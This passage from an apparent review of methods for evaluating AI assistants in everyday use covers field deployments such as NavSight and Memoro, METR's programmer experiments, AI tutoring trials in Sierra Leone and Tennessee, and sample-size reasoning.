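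Simulated people can match real people on average but understate how much they differ from one another. In *Peeking Ahead of the Field Study*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) had 20 people cross in front of a self-driving car and showed videos of the task to 20 AI personas modelled on them. The average crossing time was 5.25 seconds for the people and 5.07 for the personas, but the personas varied less. Gui and colleagues suggest using such personas to prepare field studies, which is reasonable, since finding a flaw in the instructions is much cheaper before the field study begins.

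Data from real users can improve a simulation. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) collected 7,336 conversations in which people used a language model to answer test questions. The model's accuracy when answering alone did not predict how accurate people were with its help. Further training on some of the conversations made a simulated user considerably better at predicting people's accuracy on questions it had not seen. Developers would still need to collect conversations with real people first, and possibly again when the assistant or its users change.

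Even if these simulations imitated conversations better, they would not measure uptake, because the simulated user cannot choose whether to start one. Bean and colleagues instructed each simulated patient to begin by talking to the assistant. A real person with a headache may take a painkiller and go to bed without consulting an assistant.

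## Longitudinal field deployments

People in a field deployment can choose not to use the assistant, which a simulated user cannot do and a laboratory participant is unlikely to do. Most deployments are also longitudinal, collecting logs or surveys over days, weeks or months.

### How a deployment runs

A deployment usually begins with a training session and ends with an interview. Wu and colleagues studied NavSight, the phone app that highlights outdoor objects for people with low vision. They met each participant in person, installed the app and practised every feature with them on a nearby pavement. The app then logged each session, and participants reported in a daily survey how helpful, safe, accurate and distracting the app had been. Before the final interview, the researchers checked each person's logs, survey answers and screenshots for unusual moments to ask about.

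Wu and colleagues asked participants to use the app for at least two hours, spread over four days and four kinds of situation, and extended the study for anyone who fell short, so participants were not entirely free to ignore it. Minimum-use requirements like this are common. In *Audio-Augmented Sensory Technology for Everyday Mindfulness* (2026), participants had to use a sound-amplifying device for at least 30 minutes a day for a week, and the researchers also suggested kinds of activity for the first two days. In the week-long study that preceded SpeechLess, Kim and colleagues asked people to wear commercial smart glasses for at least six hours a day.

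A quota yields data from people who would otherwise have given up early, but it makes the amount of use hard to interpret. The NavSight study required participants to use the app on four days, so the fact that all twelve used it on at least five is weak evidence of steady interest. One participant kept using it after the study ended, which is better evidence of voluntary use. Researchers who want both kinds of information could set a quota for the first week and then lift it.

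Deployments are also laborious. *From Our Lab to Their Homes* (2024), an account of long-term research on voice assistants with older adults, describes difficulties with recruitment, scheduling, logistics, following the protocol and ending the study. These difficulties help explain why so many deployments have a dozen participants and last a week or two.

### Logs, diaries, prompts and interviews

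Usage logs do not depend on anyone's memory, but researchers still have to decide what counts as one use. An 88-year-old NavSight participant thought it unsafe to walk with the app open, so he stopped at driveways and junctions, opened it to check the scene, and closed it again. He did this 28 times in one 36-minute outing. Wu and colleagues counted periods of use less than five minutes apart as a single session, so their results show him using the app rarely but for long stretches. A count of launches would have made him look like one of the heaviest users.

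Logs also don't record how people react. For *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants*, Mahmood, Wang and Huang (2026) put smart speakers in the homes of 15 people aged 66 to 94 for four weeks. They added a recorder that kept running for ten seconds after each exchange to capture how people responded to errors and tried to recover from them. The study collected 2,552 exchanges, about six per person per day.

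Heavy use can hide dissatisfaction. In *An Open Book, On Whose Terms?* (2026), an older woman and a relative living elsewhere received daily summaries of her activities, which a language model wrote from sensor data. Over three months, she logged in on 96% of the days with a summary, and the relative on 90%. Yet at the first check-in interview, she complained that the summaries were inaccurate. The facts were right, but the wording gave her the impression that she "did nothing" all day.

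Daily diaries can record what people wanted and where they were, but only if people remember to fill them in. In *Screen or No Screen?* (2023), older adults answered diary questions through a voice assistant. Thirteen relied on memory or routine to remind them, and only three used reminders, notes or a calendar. One participant usually filled in the diary when they saw the device, which was sometimes covered by papers. Forgotten entries seriously bias a study of a memory assistant, because the people who forget most will probably leave the most gaps. They may also forget the diary on the days they forget the assistant, so the missing entries would be the least favourable ones.

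Asking people questions immediately after each use avoids relying on their memory. Gonzalez, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications*, built an app that described photographs for blind people and people with low vision, then asked a few questions about each description. A diary of this kind doesn't record the occasions when someone decided against using the app. The NavSight survey partly filled that gap by asking people, on days without use, why they had not used it. Questions after every use also make the assistant more work to use, and may discourage short or trivial requests.

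The messages sent at random moments, suggested earlier, are an example of experience sampling, in which researchers send people short questions at set or random times. Random timing prevents participants from reporting only the memorable moments, so the answers also cover the many hours when nothing happened. Experience sampling at random times is therefore the best of these instruments for estimating how often people need help and how often they then use the assistant.

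The main weakness of prompting participants is that some prompts go unanswered. Suppose a woman spends half her day at home, where she needs help with her memory at 10% of the prompts, and half out, where she needs it at 30%. The true average is 20%, but if she answers 90% of the prompts at home and only 40% of those outside, her answers will average about 16%. Each prompt also reminds her that she owns an assistant, which may make her use it more.

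Closing interviews are the best way to learn participants' reasons, but people remember recent and striking events better than ordinary days. Showing them their own logs and screenshots, as Wu and colleagues did, makes the interview less dependent on memory. *From Our Lab to Their Homes* lists stronger bonds with participants among the benefits of home research, but those bonds could also make participants reluctant to criticize, out of kindness to the researchers. Interview counts can also be wrong. Kim and colleagues report that nine participants avoided speaking aloud to the glasses, although only eight people took part.

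### Failures and uses that nobody planned for

The week outdoors with NavSight revealed many problems. Ten of the twelve participants had trouble seeing the screen in sunshine, and three stopped using the app when the light was too bright. After rain, the app marked reflections in puddles as pavement and missed kerbs that had darkened. Participants also couldn't easily tell kerb from pavement after rain, so they most needed the app in the conditions where it was least reliable.

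Some mistakes mattered far more than others. Participants did not mind when the app outlined a harmless object, and one found it useful that the app marked shop aisles as pavements. But sometimes the app coloured a step as part of the pavement, which hid the change in height. The usual accuracy score for such software treats these errors alike. It also averages over all kinds of object, which conceals differences between them. In Wu and colleagues' tests on stored images, the software missed 17% of cars but 79% of pedestrian crossings.

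Six participants worried that using the app in public would make them look as if they were filming, and a passer-by asked one woman what she was doing. She gave the app the lowest rating for comfort in public on all seven days. However, eight participants liked that holding up a phone, unlike carrying a white cane, did not reveal their poor sight.

One participant darkened the app's background until the screen went black, thought it was a fault and left it that way for three days. In a laboratory, the researcher would probably have fixed it within a minute. Participants also found uses that the developers had not planned, such as judging the length of a queue at a zoo and following a football match. Three noticed that cracks and other hazards appeared as holes in the coloured pavement, so they used the app to spot things it could not recognise.

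The earlier study of photograph descriptions also had surprising results. Sixteen people used the app for two weeks, taking at least one photograph a day. As well as identifying objects and finding out what was around them, they used it to avoid touching something disgusting or dangerous, to check whether anyone else was there, and to settle disagreements with blind friends about how something looked. Their average satisfaction rating was only 2.76 out of 5. But Gonzalez and colleagues found that satisfaction did not consistently follow accuracy, because people could sometimes work out what they needed from a poor description. For example, someone who knows what is in the kitchen cupboard can make use of "a red can" even if the app cannot name the soup. Scoring the descriptions without their users would not show whether people could use them in this way.

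### The second Memoro study and the consent of bystanders

Zulfikar and colleagues' field study of Memoro is closer to the main question because it put a memory assistant into older people's daily lives for ten days. The researchers based the new version's reminders and daily summaries on a survey of 100 older adults' needs, and the software creates the reminders from what the wearer says. The ten participants planned with it in the morning, used it for support during the day and reviewed their conversations at night. Some used it to prepare for sensitive conversations or to reflect on how they talked to others, uses that questions about a fictional software engineer could not have revealed.

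Zulfikar and colleagues conclude that, once the device proves useful, wearers' view of continuous recording "shifts from intrusive to integral". The evidence is thin. The project lists only the 2024 laboratory paper among its publications, and the short public summary of the field study reports neither a comparison group nor how many people changed their minds. It also describes only how the wearers felt about recording, and the people they talked to may have felt differently.

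The need for consent from everyone present limits what a memory assistant can store. More than twenty years ago, in *An Audio-Based Personal Memory Aid*, Vemuri, Schmandt and colleagues described a wearable recorder that they had wanted to run almost continuously with little effort from the wearer. This was impossible because everyone present had to agree to each recording. Wearers had to ask as they greeted people, as in "Good to see you. May I record this?" Supervisors felt especially uneasy about asking their subordinates. One of the developers, who used the device for two years, sensed discomfort in some colleagues who had agreed, and recorded them less often. Wearers also often forgot to switch the recorder on.

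The missing conversations are unlikely to be typical, because permission is probably hardest to get for tense or private conversations and those with strangers. If an earpiece could store only 60% of its owner's conversations, and the owner needed help equally often in all of them, the 1.6 helpful moments a day in the earlier example would fall to about one. The loss would be greater if the owner needed help more often in the unrecorded ones.

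Recording less is one way to protect bystanders. PsyPost's *A small device tracked older adults conversations* describes a study in Switzerland in which 83 people wore a recorder that captured 50 seconds of sound every 18 minutes while they were awake. Four weeks of these samples can show how much people talk. But a memory assistant could not work this way, because the recorder captures less than 5% of the day and would completely miss about 40% of ten-minute conversations.

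Privacy protections can also prevent researchers from explaining a failure. To protect bystanders, the NavSight team made the app play a shutter sound for each screenshot and blurred faces before analysis. They did not store the camera feed or what the software recognised in it, so they could not measure how often rain or shadow caused the errors participants described. Signals to bystanders can also draw unwanted attention. Some wearers of the smart glasses felt that the blinking light, which showed that the assistant was listening, made people stare.

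### Home visits and imagined years

Researchers sometimes use the language of deployment for studies that lack an essential part of one. *MemPal* (Maniar, Chan et al., 2025) tested an assistant that helps older people find lost objects. The user wears a camera at the neck, software logs where each object was last seen, and the assistant answers questions such as "Pal, where are my keys?" aloud. Fifteen people aged 62 to 96 tried it at home in sessions of about two and a half hours. They put 20 objects, most of them brought by the researchers, around the house. Forty minutes later, they had three minutes to find each one, using spoken answers, pictures or no aid.

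Maniar and colleagues describe their study as "in-the-wild", but they chose the tasks and the timing, so it was a laboratory study held in people's homes. Using real homes was still useful because each had its own layout, and the software had to recognise the rooms from a short video tour. It gave the wrong room in 22% of its answers, which is better evidence of its accuracy in ordinary houses than a result from one furnished laboratory would be.

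The results also show how a choice in the analysis can make a study less representative of daily life. Participants found 97% of the objects with spoken answers and 81% without help, but the first figure leaves out the 28% of cases in which MemPal answered wrongly. When those cases were included, the difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.054), although participants still searched fewer rooms. Leaving out wrong answers shows how much correct answers help, but people who own the device will get both, so the analysis that includes wrong answers is more relevant to its usefulness.

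*MeBo Leaves a Piece of You Behind* (Rahman, Nasri and colleagues, 2026) describes a study further removed from daily life. MeBo is a voice companion that talks with older people about their memories and returns to them in later conversations. Since such a relationship needs time to develop, the researchers simulated a year in a single 90-minute video call. Twenty participants played Alex Mitchell, a fictional 65-year-old, using eight cards that outlined the year. The team had already filled MeBo's memory with details about Alex's family, garden and wedding song.

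Participants gave an average rating of 6.24 out of 7 when asked whether the cards conveyed a connected year with a shared history. Rahman and colleagues take this as confirmation that the scenarios conveyed the passage of time. It confirms that people could imagine a year with MeBo, but not that they would still be talking to it in the eighth month. In the imagined year, nobody got bored or fell ill, and MeBo did not keep mishearing names for months. Even without these problems, seven of the 20 participants rated their intention to use MeBo at or below the midpoint of the scale, despite an average usability score of 88 out of 100.

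The method is useful for early design decisions. Participants valued being able to delete stored memories, and some wanted to keep parts of their lives private from their families. Learning this from scenario cards takes much less time and effort than discovering it after a year of recording.

| Study | Setting | Who chose the tasks | Time with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| NavSight (Wu and colleagues) | Participants' own outdoor routes | Participants, with a quota | About a week |
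| Photograph descriptions (Gonzalez and colleagues) | Wherever participants were | Participants, with a quota | Two weeks |
| Second Memoro study (Zulfikar and colleagues) | Everyday life | Participants | Ten days |
| MemPal (Maniar and colleagues) | Participants' homes | Researchers | 2.5 hours |
| MeBo (Rahman and colleagues) | Video call | Researchers | 90 minutes, representing a year |

### How long a deployment has to last

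People often use a new device more at first because it is new. This is the novelty effect, and a short study can mistake it for lasting interest. Suppose the owner of an earpiece asks eight questions a day at the start and eventually settles at two, with the excess halving every week. After w weeks the daily number of questions is

2 + 6 × 0.5ʷ

A study of only the first week would find an average of just over six questions a day, three times the long-term average of two. The weekly average would not come close to two until the fifth week. Real novelty effects may fade at a different rate, but researchers can learn that rate only by continuing the study until use levels off.

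Use can also grow as people learn. Five NavSight participants found the app less distracting as the week went on. One rated it very distracting on her first day, when she worried about where her feet were going, and only a little distracting on her last. A one-day test would have overstated how distracting the app was for her. Learning can increase use while fading novelty reduces it, so a steady average may hide both. Rahman and colleagues cite long-term studies of voice assistants in which some people kept up their use, some never used them much, some tapered off and others started using them heavily only later. Researchers should therefore plot each person's use separately.

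Researchers need to record drop-out, when a participant leaves the study, separately from abandonment, when a participant stops using the assistant. People who abandon the assistant can still answer the diary, and researchers need those answers to learn why they stopped. If researchers treat abandonment as the end of participation, the data from later weeks will come only from satisfied users.

A short study of a few people can easily miss abandonment. If each owner had a 5% chance of giving up in any week, about three-quarters would give up within six months. But in a one-week study of twelve people, there would be a 54% chance that nobody gave up. NavSight's quota made abandonment even harder to detect. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that one week was too short to show whether people would eventually stop using the app because of its faults.

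People often give up on assistants for mundane reasons. Six of the eight people who wore smart glasses for a week found few new questions to ask beyond weather, traffic and buses. McDougle, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Considerations in a Digital Compensatory Application for Older Adults with Memory Concerns*, studied why older adults did or did not take up a memory app. Among those who did not, the most prominent barriers were a preference for the tools they already had, functional limitations and trouble with the technology. Better answers from the underlying model would remove none of these barriers.

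The right length for a deployment also depends on how often the need arises. Ten days may be enough to study forgotten shopping lists. But someone who sees a doctor every three months has about a one-in-nine chance of an appointment in that time, so a study of ten such people would include about one appointment. Several months is a more sensible minimum for testing an assistant meant to help people remember medical advice.

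In longer studies, the assistant and the procedure may change along the way. In *An Open Book, On Whose Terms?*, researchers approved every summary for the first 80 days and then let the system send them unchecked. The later weeks were more like ordinary use, but any change in the woman's opinion could have come from the new procedure as well as from familiarity. Researchers need to log changes to the assistant and procedure, including language model updates, as carefully as they log use.

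### Use and praise without a comparison

A deployment can measure the outcome with the assistant and much of the cost of using it, but even a year-long one cannot measure Y₀ in the earlier formula for net benefit, the outcome with the person's usual means. Continued use shows that people find the assistant worth opening, but they may enjoy it, feel safer with it or have paid for it, and still miss as many appointments as before.

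One woman in the NavSight study reported that the app had alerted her to a car turning into a driveway in front of her, which she believed she would otherwise have missed. She may be right, but she might also have been watching the road if she had not been holding the phone. No participant reported a fall or injury while using the app, but the average length and number of sessions suggest that the whole group used it for only about 30 hours, too little to detect a change in the rate of such rare events.

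Comparing one deployment with an earlier one is unreliable. *Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation* (Gonzalez Penuela, Hu and colleagues, 2025) followed up the study of photograph descriptions, using an app built on the language model GPT-4o. Average satisfaction was 4.15 out of 5, up from 2.76 in the earlier study. The better model probably explains much of the increase, but the participants were different and the new app could also answer follow-up questions. The 4.15 average also comes from a first analysis of 60 diary entries by six of the 20 participants.

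Greater satisfaction may not mean better decisions either. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues cite an experiment in which blind people and people with low vision tended to find long answers plausible whether or not they were correct. Participants in the new deployment trusted the app enough to ask about doses of medicine. They could rate a confident wrong answer five out of five in the diary and still be harmed by it. Researchers would not discover the mistake from the diary unless they checked the photograph.

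Some researchers limit their claims accordingly. *Remindful* (2026) presents a reminder system for people with dementia, which its developers tried in two households for four and eight weeks. The paper rightly describes its analysis of this small sample as "descriptive rather than comparative or inferential".

Defenders of deployments can reply that many useful findings need no comparison group. One well-documented case is enough to show that an app can hide a step or that a blackened screen can confuse its owner for three days. The cause is often clear too, as when changing the setting back fixed the screen. A researcher also could not have designed an experiment on cracks that show up as holes before a participant had noticed them. For a developer deciding what to fix, a week of such discoveries may be more useful than a precise estimate of the average benefit of a version that will soon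 be obsolete.

A field deployment without a comparison group can show what can happen when people use an assistant, but not how often it happens or whether people are better off. A hospital choosing between an assistant and paper notebooks needs to know the outcome with each. The deployment can show which outcomes to measure, how long people take to get used to the assistant, and which faults to fix first. To estimate the benefit, researchers then have to randomly assign who gets the assistant, or when they get it.

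## Randomised experiments in everyday settings

Random assignment makes the people, weeks or tasks with the assistant similar on average to those without it in all other respects, even unmeasured ones. Outside a laboratory, though, the researcher cannot stop people from borrowing a device, putting off a task until the assistant is available again, or dropping out because they dislike their assigned group. Which of these distorts the results most depends on whether the researcher randomises people, weeks or tasks.

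### Assigning people, weeks, tasks or moments

The simplest method is to randomly assign each person to have the assistant or go without it. A memory clinic with 200 patients might randomly choose 100 to receive an earpiece now and give the others theirs in six months. Nobody switches during the comparison, so the assistant's effects cannot carry over from one condition to the other. The main danger is contamination, in which people in the comparison group use the assistant or something like it. For example, a patient without an earpiece can install a free AI app or ask a spouse who has an earpiece.

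People can also behave differently when they know which group they are in. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* describes two opposite reactions among people without the assistant. They may become discouraged and make less effort, which exaggerates the assistant's benefit, or try harder to prove they can manage, which hides it. Where people share answers, as in a household, school class or office team, the guidelines recommend assigning all the members to the same group.

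Randomly assigning days or weeks lets each person serve as their own comparison, as in the Memoro laboratory study, but carry-over is a serious problem. Someone who asks the earpiece for a neighbour's name on Monday may still know it on Tuesday, when the earpiece is off. If the earpiece adds two remembered facts a day and half of that gain persists into the days without it, the experiment will show a benefit of only one fact a day. The experiment can also overstate the benefit. An owner who has stopped writing notes may remember less on days without the earpiece than they did before they owned it, and that loss would appear as a benefit of the device. Longer periods help with both problems, as does ignoring the first days after each switch.

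METR's experiments on coding assistants randomised tasks, allowing AI on some and forbidding it on others. This design suits work that divides into separate tasks, but the tasks are seldom fully independent. Code that an AI wrote for one task is still in the project when the next begins, and a programmer may learn something from the AI that speeds up later work without it. Programmers may also use AI on tasks where it is forbidden. Becker and colleagues checked 54 screen recordings for this kind of contamination and found three instances.

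In a micro-randomised trial, the software randomises whether the assistant helps each time it could, often several times a day. Suppose an earpiece recognises people as they approach. At each encounter, it is randomly assigned to whisper the person's name or stay silent, and the researcher checks whether the wearer greets the person by name. Twenty wearers with five encounters a day would produce 2,800 random assignments in four weeks. But the encounters are close together, so a wearer who hears a name at ten o'clock probably still remembers it at noon, and wearers may learn to ignore frequent whispers. The trial also measures only the effect of one more whisper on someone who already hears many, which may differ from the effect of owning the earpiece.

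Researchers sometimes use the term "micro-randomised" more loosely. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) applies it to its British trials of a science revision tutor, but these appear to have randomised students rather than moments.

### The effect of the offer and the effect of use

Some people who receive an assistant never use it. Comparing only those who do use it with the group that had no assistant undoes the random assignment. The users chose to use it, perhaps because they forget more than others or like gadgets, and nobody knows who in the comparison group would have made the same choice.

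An intention-to-treat analysis avoids this by comparing everyone offered the assistant with everyone not offered it, whatever they did afterwards. It estimates the effect of the offer. If the offer does nothing for people whose use it does not change, then

effect of the offer = (u₁ − u₀) × effect among people who use the assistant because of the offer

where u₁ is the share who use it in the group with the offer and u₀ the share in the group without. Suppose an assistant raises recall by 0.4 standard deviations among its users, a quarter of the people offered it use it, and nobody else can get it. The effect of the offer is then 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. If 75% of the first group and 25% of the second used such an assistant, the effect would be 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

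Researchers can estimate the effect of using an assistant by dividing the effect of offering it by the difference in use between the groups. In Becker and colleagues' experiment, programmers used no AI in 16.4% of the tasks that allowed it, according to labelled recordings. Dividing the 19% slowdown by 0.836, the share of tasks in which they did use AI, gives a slowdown of about 23% for those tasks. This assumes that permission to use AI made no difference to the other tasks, which is plausible for coding assistants but less so for memory aids, because someone who never consults an earpiece may still stop taking notes when they have one. The guidelines recommend intention to treat as the main analysis and the effect among users as a secondary check.

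Intention-to-treat analysis requires an outcome for everyone, and people who leave often provide none. In the British tutoring trials, 929 students took the first test and 644 took the second. The loss was 33.2% among students revising as usual and 27.7% among those with the tutor. The reported effect of 0.33 standard deviations is labelled intention-to-treat but is based only on students who took the second test. The true effect is larger than 0.33 if the comparison group lost mostly weak students, because its average is then too high, and smaller if it lost mostly strong ones.

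### How many people an experiment needs

For a comparison of two equal groups of people, a common rule is

people per group ≈ 16 / d²

where d is the effect in standard deviations. It gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect. The 16 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², which is 15.7. The figure 1.96 belongs to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% chance. An effect of 0.3 thus requires 16 / 0.09, or about 178 people in each group.

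Because d is squared, low uptake is very expensive. The table assumes an effect of 0.4 among users and none among non-users.

| Share who use the assistant | Effect of the offer | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.4 | 100 |
| 75% | 0.3 | 178 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 400 |
| 25% | 0.1 | 1,600 |

A laboratory study that makes everyone use the assistant needs 200 people in total, while a field experiment in which a quarter use it needs 3,200 to detect the same benefit to users. A field experiment with 100 people per group may therefore find no effect even if the assistant is good, because few people use it.

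The guidelines suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 when no better estimate exists. For new claims about AI, they also set a stricter limit of 0.5% on the risk of a false alarm. This raises the constant in the sample-size formula from 16 to about 27, so detecting an effect of 0.3 would require about 300 people per group. Testing whether the effect differs between two kinds of people takes roughly four times as many participants.

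The rule applies to independent participants. When an experiment randomises whole classes, students in the same class resemble one another, partly because they share a teacher, so each extra classmate adds less information than a student from another class. Randomising weeks or tasks within each person yields more information per person, because it removes differences between people from the comparison.

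### METR's experiments with programmers

The sixteen programmers in METR's first experiment had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Becker and colleagues paid them $150 an hour. Before the researchers randomly decided whether a task would allow AI, the programmers forecast how long the task would take with and without AI. Of the 246 tasks they completed, 136 allowed AI and 110 did not. Because the programmers had defined the tasks in advance, splitting the same work into more pieces when using AI could not create an apparent gain.

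The programmers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, while outside experts in economics and machine learning predicted reductions of 39% and 38%. Instead, AI increased working time by 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. In the raw averages, tasks that allowed AI took 34% longer, but they were also slightly harder by the programmers' own forecasts, and the analysis corrected for this.

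Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. These included the programmers' deep knowledge of their projects, which left AI little to add, and the AI's unreliable output. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its work. The experiment was too small to test the explanations separately.

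The programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown result is now out of date. The saving they believed in afterwards differed from their logged times by 39 percentage points. That gap remains more relevant because it depends less on the tool.

The follow-up, which covered 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks, estimated time savings of 18% for returning programmers and 4% for new ones, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR (2026) considers these estimates an unreliable guide to the effect of AI, mainly because some programmers refused to take part and others withheld tasks.

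An experiment can greatly underestimate the time AI saves if participants withhold the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a programmer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI would save 5% of the time on 60 of them and 50% on the other 40, for an average saving of 23%. If the programmer submits only the first 60, the measured saving will be 5%, however carefully the tasks are assigned. Random assignment makes the submitted tasks comparable with one another, but it provides no information about the tasks left out.

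METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made programmers less willing to work without AI. Measuring time had become harder too, because programmers who work on one task while an AI agent handles another cannot easily say how long the agent's task took. METR thinks its estimates are probably too low. That is reasonable given the missing tasks and people, but errors in the recorded times could bias the estimates in either direction.

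Each remedy METR is considering has a drawback. Assigning programmers instead of tasks would remove the temptation to withhold particular tasks, but people who depend on AI would be even less likely to enrol, and the experiment would be less precise. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to follow the rules. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would also prevent withholding, but the experiment would then resemble a laboratory study.

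METR's next result, in May 2026, came from a survey rather than an experiment. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed their work. Their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast, while median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for things they otherwise wouldn't have bothered to do, such as making an interactive dashboard for their data. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the respondents may be unusually interested in AI. The survey is weak evidence of the size of the gain, but METR points out that experiments may become more expensive as people give up more by working without AI.

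### AI tutors and the problem of getting students to use them

Schools can maintain random assignment more easily than employers because they decide what happens in lessons and already test every student. Two large trials from 2026 had very different levels of use.

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. Within each school and grade, half of the classes were randomly assigned to use Gemini, Google's AI model, in half of their lessons for eight weeks. The teachers planned these lessons, students worked with Gemini in pairs, and the class then discussed what they had learned. Teachers in both groups received the same training, so the training could not explain a difference in results. An outside organisation set the tests and scored them without knowing which classes had used Gemini.

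Being in a Gemini class raised scores by 0.26 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.49. A simple experiment with 290 unrelated students would give an interval about as wide, which shows how much precision is lost by assigning whole classes. The p-value of 0.029 would meet the usual standard of evidence but not the stricter one in the guidelines.

Students in the Gemini classes averaged about 15 hours of use, and 69% reached the intended 12 hours. Google estimates that reaching 12 hours raised scores by 0.38 standard deviations, but this assumes that students who fell short of 12 hours gained nothing. Google's other estimate, 0.016 standard deviations per hour, implies a gain of about 0.19 from 12 hours. The lower figure is more believable, although it assumes that every hour helps equally.

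*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where students below grade level attended daily remedial mathematics sessions. The researchers randomly assigned some grades in each school to spend those sessions on Khan Academy, a website of lessons and exercises, with access to its AI tutor, Khanmigo. Students mostly ignored the tutor. Assignment to Khan Academy with Khanmigo raised scores by about 0.06 standard deviations per school year, and by about 0.08 in the second year.

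During the second year, 96% of students in the records sent Khanmigo at least one message. But the median student wrote to it on only a third of practice days, and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Of all messages, 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Others were bare answers, clicks on suggested prompts, or requests for jokes. After Khan Academy made Khanmigo open automatically in January 2026, the share of sessions in which students wrote to it did not detectably change.

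Many students left the remedial sessions once their scores improved. Oreopoulos and Low followed the intention-to-treat principle and kept these students in the analysis. Dropping them would have removed more of the stronger students from the assigned group than from the comparison group, and the two groups would no longer have been alike at the start of each term.

Scaling up the second-year result to estimate the effect on students still in the sessions gives 0.14 standard deviations. Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, singles out this figure as the one to "anchor on" in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. Khan Academy did not design or run the trial. The figure is the effect of attending remedial sessions with the whole programme, not of using the AI tutor. It is also an upper limit if students who left the sessions kept some of what they had learned.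 A school district deciding whether to adopt the programme needs the smaller, unscaled figure, because some of its students will also leave the sessions.

The trial cannot show what Khanmigo contributed. Teachers in most of the comparison grades also used practice software, and the gains were about what earlier research would predict from Khan Academy without AI. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* describes a better test, in which more than 6,000 students in the same district used one practice program, with AI help included or left out at random. Students with AI progressed more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but answered the ones they attempted more accurately.

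Uptake explains some of the contrast between Sierra Leone and Tennessee, but probably not all of it. In the second year, assigned students in Tennessee practised for about 11 hours on average, not far below the 15 hours in Sierra Leone, yet the effect was about a third as large. The two trials differed more in how much of that time involved the AI. In Sierra Leone the teacher had students work with Gemini as the lesson, whereas in Tennessee each student had to decide to ask for help. The alternatives also differed, since students in Sierra Leone would otherwise have had ordinary lessons in a country short of qualified teachers, while many in Tennessee would have had other adaptive software.

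Extra encouragement does not necessarily solve the problem of low use. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports two trials of an AI reading tutor. Nearly half of the children left to use it on their own never did, despite having time set aside for it, and the others averaged two to five minutes a week. Human helpers added one to four minutes to that, and Oreopoulos and Low report that reading scores did not improve.

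Using an AI assistant more does not always improve results. Oreopoulos and Low cite an experiment in which high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but then did worse in exams taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided this harm.

University trials add a further difficulty because "an AI tutor" can mean many things. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), instructors built their own tools. Some tools explained concepts and course deadlines, some coached students through problems without giving the answer, and others ran practice exams. According to the title, the tools improved learning overall, but an average over such different tools gives a lecturer little guidance on which to build.

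### When the model changes during the experiment

Unlike a drug in a trial, the model behind an assistant can change during an experiment, sometimes without the company announcing it. The guidelines therefore advise researchers to request one fixed version for the whole experiment (called pinning the model) and to record the version and settings.

Google deliberately did not keep the same model throughout its Sierra Leone experiment. The classes with Gemini used 2.5 Pro for the first six weeks and 3.0 Pro for the last three, since any ordinary class would have received the update. The switch does not undermine the comparison, because classes with and without Gemini ran at the same time. But the result is the combined effect of six weeks with one model followed by three with another, and nobody can tell from the final test how much each contributed.

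A model update is a bigger problem when the same person switches between having and not having the assistant. If everyone spent October without an earpiece and November with one, researchers couldn't separate the effect of a better model released in November from the effect of having an earpiece at all. Randomising the order separately for each person prevents this. Updates to public chatbots can also affect the comparison group, whose members may start using those chatbots halfway through the study.

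A long trial that pins its model may end with a precise result about a model that the provider has withdrawn. *StudentBench* (2026) instead added new models as they appeared. It randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate study, to different AI tutors without telling them which model they had. The fairest comparison between an old and a new model uses only students who joined while both were available, because later students may differ from earlier ones. Pinning is usually the better choice for an experiment lasting a few weeks, but it may be impossible over a year.

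### Randomising which conversations a memory assistant can use

Programmers resisted giving up AI for half of their tasks, and people who rely on a memory assistant may be just as reluctant to give it up for half of their weeks. A researcher can avoid asking this of them by randomising conversations instead of weeks. The wearer keeps the earpiece throughout, and it records every conversation in which everyone present has agreed to be recorded. After each conversation, the software randomly either adds the recording to the searchable store or holds it back. A week later, the researcher tests the wearer's recall of both sets of conversations.

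Because the draw happens after each conversation, the wearer cannot listen less carefully to the ones that the earpiece will store. Both halves also come from the same person in the same weeks, with the same model. Someone who does not know the result of the draw should write the test questions from the recordings and test each conversation only once, because answering questions about a conversation can strengthen the memory of it.

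The researcher has to decide whether wearers may use the earpiece during the test. Testing with the earpiece measures whether it gives them access to facts they would otherwise have lost, while testing without it measures whether using it during the week helped them remember unaided. The earpiece could greatly improve a person's access to facts without improving their unaided memory at all.

Carry-over occurs when a fact from a held-back conversation also comes up in a stored one. If a daughter mentions her flight time on Monday, when the conversation is held back, and again on Wednesday, when it is stored, the earpiece can still supply it. Using one random draw to assign all conversations on the same topic would prevent this but leave fewer independent draws.

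When the wearer asks about a held-back conversation, the earpiece may answer with a similar detail from a stored one. This mistake lowers recall for the held-back half and makes the assistant look better than it is. To prevent it, the software could search both halves and reply that the conversation is unavailable whenever the best match is a held-back one. Conversations in which forgetting could be dangerous, such as those with a doctor, should always be stored and excluded from the experiment.

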